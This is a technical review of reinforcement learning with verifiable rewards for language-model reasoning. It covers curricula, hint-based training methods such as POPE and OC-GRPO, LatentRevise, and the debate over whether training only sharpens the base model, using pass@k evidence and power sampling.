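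Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the policy for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage varied responses. With N = 8 and almost every attempt failing, its formula multiplies the penalty on failed responses by about 7, and there is no correct response to reinforce. Prakash and Buvanesh capped the multiplier at 3. Even on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which the model could learn with GRPO, the penalties made it repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this, but the model still did not learn the hard graphs.

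All four methods learned Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, so a simple programming error is unlikely. But the researchers had to write several of the implementations themselves, and they tested only one small model on one puzzle.

### Which easier graphs helped

When Degree-5-Path-5 graphs made up half of the training set, the same GRPO variant learned to solve Degree-10-Path-10 graphs. With Degree-2-Path-5 or Degree-5-Path-2 graphs instead, the model solved only the easy half, so the average reward levelled off near 0.5.

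The model's responses show that, with Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, it learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. Checking two of ten branches should find the right one about one time in five, but the model solved almost none of the ten-branch graphs, so it probably also failed to follow the longer branches correctly. With Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, the answer is a single connection, which the model learned to look up in the list. It never learned to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another, as Degree-5-Path-5 graphs require.

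The prover trained only on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs solved about 65% of the hard graphs, so that skill carried over directly. In the successful mixture, the model could therefore start to earn rewards on the hard graphs as it mastered the easier ones.

Trainers usually can't tell in advance which easier problems teach the right skill. Prakash and Buvanesh found that mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts also worked, and recommend including problems of every available difficulty. This advice assumes that unhelpful easy problems do no harm.

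### Easy problems that got in the way

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that easy problems can do harm. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answered fewer than half of *DAPO*'s 17,000 problems correctly in 32 attempts at each. For training, they selected 256 hard mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt so that a tight length limit would not make easy problems look hard.

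Encouraging more varied responses did not help. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its choices, made its output ever more random without making more problems solvable. Looser clipping, which lets rare successes change the policy more, had the same effect. Training directly for pass@k gave worse results as k increased. For a single problem,

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

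so this objective multiplies the ordinary gradient by at most k. When p is close to zero, there is almost nothing to multiply. Qu and colleagues add that the objective also narrows the difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses.

Adding easy problems to the training set lowered performance on the hard ones. Training on the hard problems alone brought pass@1 on them to 13.6%. It reached only 8.2% when training also included 256 easy problems, which the base model solved about 30% of the time, and 2.2% with about 1,000 easy problems. Dilution may explain part of the drop, since only a fifth of the largest mixture was hard. But dilution alone would slow progress, whereas pass@32 on the hard problems rose quickly at first and then levelled off below the result of training on them alone.

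Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which Schaul and colleagues demonstrated in their toy problem, where learning one task held back another. Most of the signal comes from problems the policy already solves, so the policy masters one thing at a time, with plateaus in between, even when learning several at once would be faster.

To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained on two problems, one easy and one hard. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower than training on it alone. A closely related easy problem, which the base model solved as often as the unrelated one, was far less harmful. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem slightly sped up learning or still slowed it down.

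*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar conflict. RLVR mostly improved performance on problems that were already easy or familiar. Prolonged training on hard problems raised pass@k but made the model gradually forget easy ones.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in whether the model could learn from the hard problems alone. On the star graph, training on only the hard task achieved nothing, so the easy graphs had no progress to disrupt. Qu and colleagues' problems were very hard, but the base model solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts in a later evaluation, and ordinary reinforcement learning made progress on them. Easy problems therefore competed with an existing training signal in that study.

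This can't explain why some easy graphs helped and others did not. It seems to matter whether the easy problems exercise the skill that the hard ones need. Qu and colleagues chose their easy problems by success rate, whereas Degree-5-Path-5 graphs require the same search as the larger ones.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested this explanation with 1,012 chains, each made of an easy, a medium and a hard programming problem based on the same underlying task. It compared training on these chains with training on unrelated problems that the model solved equally often. The chains gave better results on medium and hard problems, so the benefit depended on how the problems were related as well as on their difficulty. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) likewise found that adding loosely related families of problems does not reliably help with hard ones.

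Easier versions can also come from the hard problem itself. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems that the policy never solved and used verified solutions to identify the reasoning it lacked. When the prompt included a simpler subproblem requiring that reasoning, the policy solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. The experiment changed only the prompt, so the policy could use the missing reasoning but had not necessarily learned it. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) trained on simpler reformulations of hard problems. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% in earlier work.

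### How large the steps in difficulty can be

The size of the step from easy to hard matters even when the skill is the same. The theory of implicit curricula by Huang and colleagues treats a problem as a chain of L operations. A pre-trained network can already perform each operation, but it has to learn where in the prompt to find the next one. Ignoring lucky guesses,

success rate ≈ Δ^L

gradient ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

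where Δ is roughly the probability of getting one step right. At Δ = 0.9, the model solves 59% of 5-step problems, 21% of 15-step problems and 0.9% of 45-step problems. At Δ = 0.99, the figures are 95%, 86% and 64%. Practice on short problems can therefore bring longer ones within reach without any schedule, which is why Huang and colleagues call the curriculum implicit.

Because of the factor 1 − Δ, the signal from short problems fades as the model masters them. Longer problems have a lower Δ at first, since the network must pick the right operation from a longer list. If the next problems are only a few times longer, they begin to give a signal before the short ones stop, and learning moves smoothly from one length to the next. If they are much longer, the model must keep improving on the weak signal from problems it has almost mastered, so reward on the long problems stays near zero for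 a long time and then jumps.

Huang and colleagues derive how much time smaller steps save. Let R be the ratio between successive lengths, d the number of possible states and C a constant that describes the pre-trained network. Apart from logarithmic factors, the plateaus at a moderate R are shorter than those at a very large R by a factor of at least

d^(C² / (C + R))

The exponent shrinks as R grows, so larger steps save less time.

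Their experiments with multiplication mostly agree. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers never got an answer right in 1,000 steps. Models trained on every length from three to nine digits learned the lengths in order. When the training mixture had only three, six and nine digits, progress on six-digit numbers stalled for a long time and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast, but its mixture with larger gaps also contained longer numbers, so the gaps alone may not explain the difference.

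The star-graph results also fit the theory. Degree-5-Path-5 graphs differ from the target by a factor of two in both degree and path length, while each unsuccessful mixture differed by a factor of five in one of them. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the model solved even fewer hard problems when trained with easy problems that had a 60% success rate than with those that had a 30% success rate. But in the theory, problems differ only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also require rarer skills, or planning and search, which their analysis leaves out.

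*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes the same long stagnation and sudden success on hard problems in RLVR. Such jumps alone don't confirm the theory, because a small success rate produces them even without easier problems.

### Starting from part of a solution

When no suitable easier problems are available, trainers can make a hard problem easier by giving the model part of the solution, as Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) does.

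1. The trainer takes a known solution to each hard problem, usually written by a person, and cuts it at evenly spaced points.
2. The base model attempts the problem with each of these opening sections in the prompt. The trainer keeps the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, it picks a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. The trainer adds the chosen opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
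4. GRPO trains the policy on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint.

The policy generates every response it learns from and is never trained to imitate the human text. Qu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the complete solutions, which left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0%.

Training with hints raised pass@1 on the hard problems, tested without hints, to 15.5%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary training. The gain in pass@16 was larger, from 32.9% to 42.5%. Hints also removed most of the harm from adding easy problems. With about 1,000 easy problems in the training mixture, pass@1 on the hard problems was 14.0% instead of 2.2%. After training on that mixture, hints also raised pass@1 on new contest problems from HMMT 2025 (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) from 37.0% to 40.5%, but pass@1 hardly changed on the easier AIME 2025 (62.0% against 61.9%).

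Practice with a hint can help a model solve problems without one because, according to Qu and colleagues, reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. While working from a hint, the model restates and reconsiders parts of it, so it learns to continue from points close to the start of the problem. Later, without the hint, it only has to reach one of those points.

They tested this by changing the instruction to forbid the policy from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the hint. Training then made the policy better at solving problems with the hint but worse without it. This result supports their explanation, although the changed instruction may also have affected the responses in other ways.

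### When a hint is worth its cost

A hint costs additional rollouts, which the trainer could instead spend on more attempts without a hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two. Suppose that K unguided attempts each succeed with probability p, and that the policy then makes K_g guided attempts that each succeed with probability s. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^K_g

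For the same number of attempts, guidance makes at least one success more likely exactly when s, the success rate per attempt with guidance, is greater than p, the rate without it. If p = 0.001 and s = 0.2, eight guided and eight unguided attempts together have an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.6% for sixteen unguided attempts.

Developers already use hints on a large scale. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu added partial outlines of the reasoning to hard problems and revealed less of each outline as training progressed. How much it revealed at first depended on how often the fine-tuned model already solved the problem.

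*AutoScaffold* (2026) has an AI system adjust the hints during training. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the system lengthened the hints for problems on which every attempt had failed, raising the length setting from 25 to 45 or 50. About 55% to 60% of these problems had at least one correct answer when they next came up, though some probably would have anyway, through chance or because the model had improved. Most of the problems on which every attempt still failed already had a setting at or near 50. Longer hints could still help those just below 50, since about 39% of the problems raised from 45 to 50 then had at least one correct answer.

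### Correcting for the hint

A policy that succeeds with a hint may have learned only how to use hints. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, give a simple example. A policy can choose between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust method, which works with probability b in both cases. If it takes the shortcut a fraction t of the time, its success rates are

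with the hint: t + (1 − t)b

without the hint: (1 − t)b

Training with the hint pushes t towards 1, and at t = 1 the policy always fails without the hint. POPE avoids this extreme by also training on unguided problems, but its updates on guided problems still optimize for success with the hint.

Off-Context GRPO, or OC-GRPO, samples responses with the hint but changes how much each token counts. The weight is the ratio

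π(token | problem, text so far) / π_old(token | problem, hint, text so far)

where π is the current policy and π_old is the policy that wrote the response. A token that the policy would have written anyway keeps a weight near 1. A token that became likely only because of the hint gets a small weight, so copying the hint earns little credit.

Let p be the success rate without the hint and q the success rate with it. For whole responses, the correction on average multiplies the credit for successes by p/q and the penalty for failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, the credit is multiplied by 0.002 and the penalty by about 2.

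The exact version therefore still starts slowly when p is small. Agrawal and colleagues prove that its average update equals the gradient of the success rate without the hint, which is proportional to p. The hints replace rare successes that get full credit with frequent ones that get very little, which can make the gradient estimate less noisy but not larger on average. The practical version applies the ratio to each token separately and clips it, so many tokens in a success reached with a hint keep most of their credit. The policy may learn from hints at a useful speed because of this departure from the exact formula.

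The researchers tested the method on MATH problems that each model had failed 64 times out of 64. There were 595 such problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hints revealed between 20% and 100% of the solution, and the researchers used the shortest one that led to a success in eight attempts. The table compares the method with ordinary GRPO and with Agrawal and colleagues' own version of POPE. "Hard problems" gives pass@16 on the training problems without hints, and "benchmarks" gives average pass@1 on three other sets of math problems.

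| Model and test | GRPO | POPE | OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, hard problems | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| 7B, benchmarks | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3B, hard problems | 6.2 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| 3B, benchmarks | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 1.5B, hard problems | 7.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 1.5B, benchmarks | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

OC-GRPO had the best benchmark average at every model size, but the two smaller models solved more of the hard training problems when trained with POPE. This would be expected if the correction discards much of the credit for guided successes. Agrawal and colleagues argue that small models suffer most from the mismatch between training with hints and solving without them. Consistent with this, two other hint methods scored below ordinary GRPO at the smaller sizes, though POPE did not. The results for the smaller models come from single runs, so differences of about a point may be due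 to chance.

Some correction is necessary if the trainer treats guided responses as if the policy had written them without a hint. When Agrawal and colleagues did this without the ratio, the gradients grew very large and the reward collapsed. Shorter hints also reduce the risk, because the correction can be larger when the hint is longer.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the mismatch by training a second model to write a hint from the problem, one of the policy's failed attempts and the reference solution. The second model gets more reward when its hint leads to both successes and failures and when the successful responses depend little on the hint. The paper proves that lower dependence implies better transfer to the problem without the hint.

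### Repairing a failed attempt

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from one of the policy's failed responses and uses no written solution, only the correct final answer, which the verifier needs anyway.

1. When every rollout for a problem fails, the trainer takes one of them and sets aside the last 20%, leaving the first 80% to revise.
2. It represents each token of the first part as a vector, the form in which a language model receives text, and keeps the model's own parameters fixed.
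3. It adjusts these vectors in ten steps to make the correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely, while keeping the text fluent. Each step moves every vector towards that of a real token, which limits how far the result can drift from ordinary language.
4. The model writes a new ending from the revised vectors. If the answer is correct, the trainer converts the vectors back into tokens and adds the whole response to the group, which now has a success to reinforce.

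In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this produced at least one correct response for about 40% of the 6,580 problems (46.6% of the training set) that the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. The new endings were often longer and included passages in which the model reconsidered an earlier step.

Guo and colleagues then trained only on problems that had failed 32 times. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

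| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 16.1 | 46.7 |
| | GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7 | 44.8 |
| | GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7 | 50.7 |
| | LatentRevise, groups of 8 | 18.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 18.2 | 64.4 |
| | GRPO, groups of 8 | 19.4 | 62.8 |
| | GRPO, groups of 16 | 21.0 | 58.9 |
| | LatentRevise, groups of 8 | 22.6 | 65.1 |

For the smaller model, LatentRevise took 7.2 hours, while GRPO took 5.8 with groups of eight and 9.6 with groups of 16. LatentRevise beat GRPO with groups of 16 by only 0.4 points in pass@1. The differences in pass@32 are also uncertain, because two of the four benchmarks are AIME contests with 30 problems each, and solving one more problem in either raises the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

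A more basic concern is that the correct answer helps shape the revised reasoning, and the verifier doesn't check whether that reasoning supports the answer. The benchmark gains suggest that many of the repaired responses were useful, but they don't show how many had sound reasoning. Without the term that points towards the correct answer, the smaller model's pass@32 fell to 39.6%, below its score before training. The method therefore depends on knowing the answer as well as on moving away from a failed attempt.

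### What each method has to be given

The methods that get past the zero-reward barrier need information that ordinary RLVR does not, or use the known answer in a new way.

| Method | What the trainer must supply |
|---|---|
| Mixing in easier problems | Related problems that the model sometimes solves |
| POPE and OC-GRPO | A correct solution to each hard problem |
| Learning to Hint | A reference solution and a second model to write hints |
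| MagicBeanStalk | A verified solution from which to build a simpler subproblem |
| LatentRevise | The final answer, in a form the model can write |

Competition mathematics usually comes with answers and often with written solutions, so all of these methods are possible there. In programming, a set of tests can check a program without containing a correct one, so LatentRevise would also need a reference program as its target, and hints would require someone to have solved the task. For problems that nobody has solved, trainers can use only easier related problems, or partial credit if the task allows it.

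Hints also help only if the model can understand them. Qu and colleagues expect that when even harder problems require knowledge the model lacks, following part of a solution may not be enough, and trainers may have to teach that knowledge directly.

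## What is the evidence that this training only sharpens the base model?

Without hints, easier problems or worked examples, RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that the policy happens to sample. Many researchers conclude that it only sharpens the base model, making correct responses that the base model already samples more likely. The alternative is expansion, where the trained model solves problems that the base model does not solve within a large, stated number of attempts. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, is more informative. If training only sharpens the base model, the base model's coverage should catch up with the trained model's once both get enough attempts.

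### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues opened the debate in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They made this comparison on models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly using trained models that other groups had released.

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
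| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The starting models for mathematics had only been pre-trained, while those for programming and images had also been fine-tuned. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and drew each token from the most probable ones that together held 95% of the probability. Most runs allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. The mathematics curves used 128 to 1,024 responses per problem, depending on the benchmark.

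The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them in all three kinds of task as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the model trained with *DAPO*'s recipe and Oat-Zero-7B led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but the base models still overtook them as k grew.

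The starting and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, the success rates are 0.90 and 0. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the two problems gives these scores:

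| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate as the base model on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. Extra attempts barely help the trained model because it almost always solves the first problem and always fails the second.

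GRPO could plausibly produce this outcome. With 16 rollouts, the first problem gives a mixed group more than 99% of the time and the second only 28% of the time, so most of the training signal comes from the first. Yue and colleagues measured a similar change in success rates on Minerva. After training, more problems had success rates near 1, fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more were never solved.

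### Were the base model's successes genuine?

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, which matters more as k grows. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, and gave at least one such response for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had sound reasoning on five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model on four of six. These checks make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the successes they cover, but they cover few problems.

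Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they took 16 responses from the trained model and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the trained model's responses were of a kind that the base model tends to produce.

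But perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can hide a few improbable ones. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. If training changes a few decisive steps, the perplexity would barely rise. Two problems are also too few to support the general claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

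### Longer training, other algorithms and distillation

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition set Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
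| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell from 66.3 to 64.3. On new problems, pass@1 rose only 3.2 points over the same period and pass@256 fell 4.4. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from overtraining on a small set.

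The choice of algorithm made little difference. The researchers compared PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and *DAPO*'s method by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On the new problems, the gaps calculated from the listed scores ranged from 41.0 points (RLOO) to 45.3 (ReMax). If the base model's pass@256 is the upper limit for a trained model's pass@1, all six methods remained far below it.

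But pass@256 barely changed in this comparison, and it sometimes rose. On the new problems, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored 69.2 to 69.7, against 69.1 for the base model. On MATH-500, all six methods finished slightly above the base model. In these runs, coverage clearly fell only with longer training.

Several changes to the setup did not remove the crossover. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

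Distillation did raise coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k tested. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base model does when it is trained on a stronger model's solutions. This doesn't show how the stronger model learned to produce those solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

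### Why theory predicts sharpening

The objective of RLVR with a KL penalty has an exact solution. Let π₀ be the base model, π the policy and β the strength of the penalty. For a single problem, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's responses. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two terms combine into

J(π) = −β × E[log(π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))]

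The expression π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z, gives one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, the base model reweighted by exp(r/β).

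All correct responses have r = 1, so they all get the same factor. If the base model is 100 times as likely to write one correct solution as another, the optimal policy is too. Training moves probability from wrong responses to correct ones, but it does not favor correct solutions that the base model rarely writes. As the penalty approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model's distribution over only the correct responses.

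This reweighting explains sharpening but not why the pass@k curves cross. It multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, so both success rates in the example rise, from 0.30 to 0.98 and from 0.02 to 0.75. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that the exact optimum can never lower pass@k for any k. Lost coverage must therefore come from real training departing from that optimum, for instance by learning from small samples.

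### The support argument and its limit

*The Invisible Leash* also argues that RLVR cannot leave the base model's support, the set of responses to which the base model gives a probability above zero. A correct response outside that set never appears among the rollouts, so no reward can make it more probable. If so, the trained model's coverage could not exceed the base model's, however many attempts both get.

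The condition never strictly holds for a language model, because the softmax function that produces its token probabilities never gives exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this and restate the claim for responses likely enough to turn up in a realistic number of samples. The restated claim is empirical. A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.037% on it, at 95% confidence. Updates to shared parameters can also make a response more probable before the policy has ever sampled it.

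The researchers tested the restated claim by counting the questions that each model solved at least once, before and after reinforcement learning. Most models answered each mathematics question up to 4,096 or 8,192 times, and each question in other subjects, such as science and programming, up to 1,024 or 2,048 times. OLMo-2-1B answered only mathematics questions, 256 times each.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
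|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some questions switch columns by chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of samples and not in the next. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. Losses exceeded gains for every model, though for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 the difference could easily be due to chance. The models could still solve most of the questions they solved before training, and in the five larger comparisons they lost 1% to 6% of them. Most of the starting models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on a plain pre-trained model.

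In one run with *DAPO*'s method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the losses grew as training continued. On OlympiadBench, the number of problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. Pass@256 dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%.

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 on Minerva from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.1%. Reinforcement learning did better than the base model on the two AIME contests, but only by one problem on one and two on the other.

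Final answers also became less varied. In the model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 61.3%, while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Entropy per token rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so a model's wording can become more varied even as its answers become less varied.

### Where the coverage goes

Zhou (July 2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this loss "pass@k inversion" and attributes it to limited sampling. The analysis focuses on boundary problems, which the base model solves about 0.2% to 10% of the time. At the low end of that range, almost every group of samples has zero advantage. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared parameters and make the policy less varied, so the rare correct solution may disappear before training reinforces it.

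Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with GRPO three times. On new problems, average pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 and average pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. On the boundary problems in a separate set of 3,000, pass@256 fell by 39 points. Zhou then excluded problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts from GRPO updates, and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the base model on them. Pass@1 then reached 29.0 and pass@256 reached 73.0, above the base model.

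The explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of zero-advantage groups, but the data need checking. Zhou reports 654 lost boundary problems but 201 lost problems overall, which can't both be right if they count the same thing. The scores for the base model and one GRPO run also exactly match Yue and colleagues' published figures at k = 1 and k = 256 on two benchmarks, so the study may not be an independent replication. It covers one model and two mathematics benchmarks.

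Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B across 13 saved versions on GSM8K. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a faulty example above a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the added-3 error, scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, with no trend. A similar probe, trained to tell early versions from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but barely above chance at the reasoning steps.

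The model's internal signal for these errors thus stayed stable while pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. This result is narrow because a model could learn new ways to solve problems without getting better at representing arithmetic errors. The first saved version came from step 200, so the study would miss any earlier change. Coverage did not shrink either, as pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three of the 128 problems tested.

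### Similar scores without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, better sampling from the base model might work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses with probability proportional to π₀(y)^α. The paper used α = 4, so a response twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no verifier and no training data.

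Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, and the base model writes "ab" with probability 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.30 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the first token is "b" 84% of the time, because "b" is the more probable first token. Power sampling chooses "a" 61% of the time, because "a" begins the most probable response. It can therefore avoid a probable first token that leads only to less probable responses.

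Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate them.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software compares how probable the base model finds the old and new versions, corrects for how the new one came about, and accepts or rejects it at random. More probable versions have a better chance.
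4. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The GRPO models in the comparison had trained on MATH, so HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, was outside their reinforcement learning training.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
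| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone gave about half to two-thirds of GRPO's gain. The Phi comparison is weaker evidence, because GRPO hardly improved that model on MATH-500 and made it worse at programming. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage at large k, while GRPO's coverage leveled off. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster method that has the same target distribution and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations.

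The result does not carry over to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 contest, power sampling scored 9.6%, no better than ordinary sampling. On the 2025 contest, it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most probable token and 22.9% for the trained model. More of power sampling's responses ended in repetition or without an answer. Even on MATH-500, power sampling gained only 2.4 points over a baseline that already used a low temperature, compared with 13.3 for GRPO.

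This shows a limit of power sampling more than it refutes the claim that training only sharpens the base model. Power sampling favours responses that are probable under the base model, whether or not they are correct, whereas reinforcement learning favours correct ones. When correct responses are rare and improbable, picking them out requires a reward.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that a small share of the trained model's token choices accounts for most of its gain. They let the base model write, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed on the most probable next token. They did this at about 4% of positions, which recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Given 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model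 61.4%.

The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning once something else chose a few tokens for it. When the researchers used the base model's own most probable token at those positions, most of the benefit beyond what the opening word provided disappeared. The trained model had learned which tokens to choose at those positions, and whether that counts as a new ability depends on how one defines the term.

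### Rewards that carry no information

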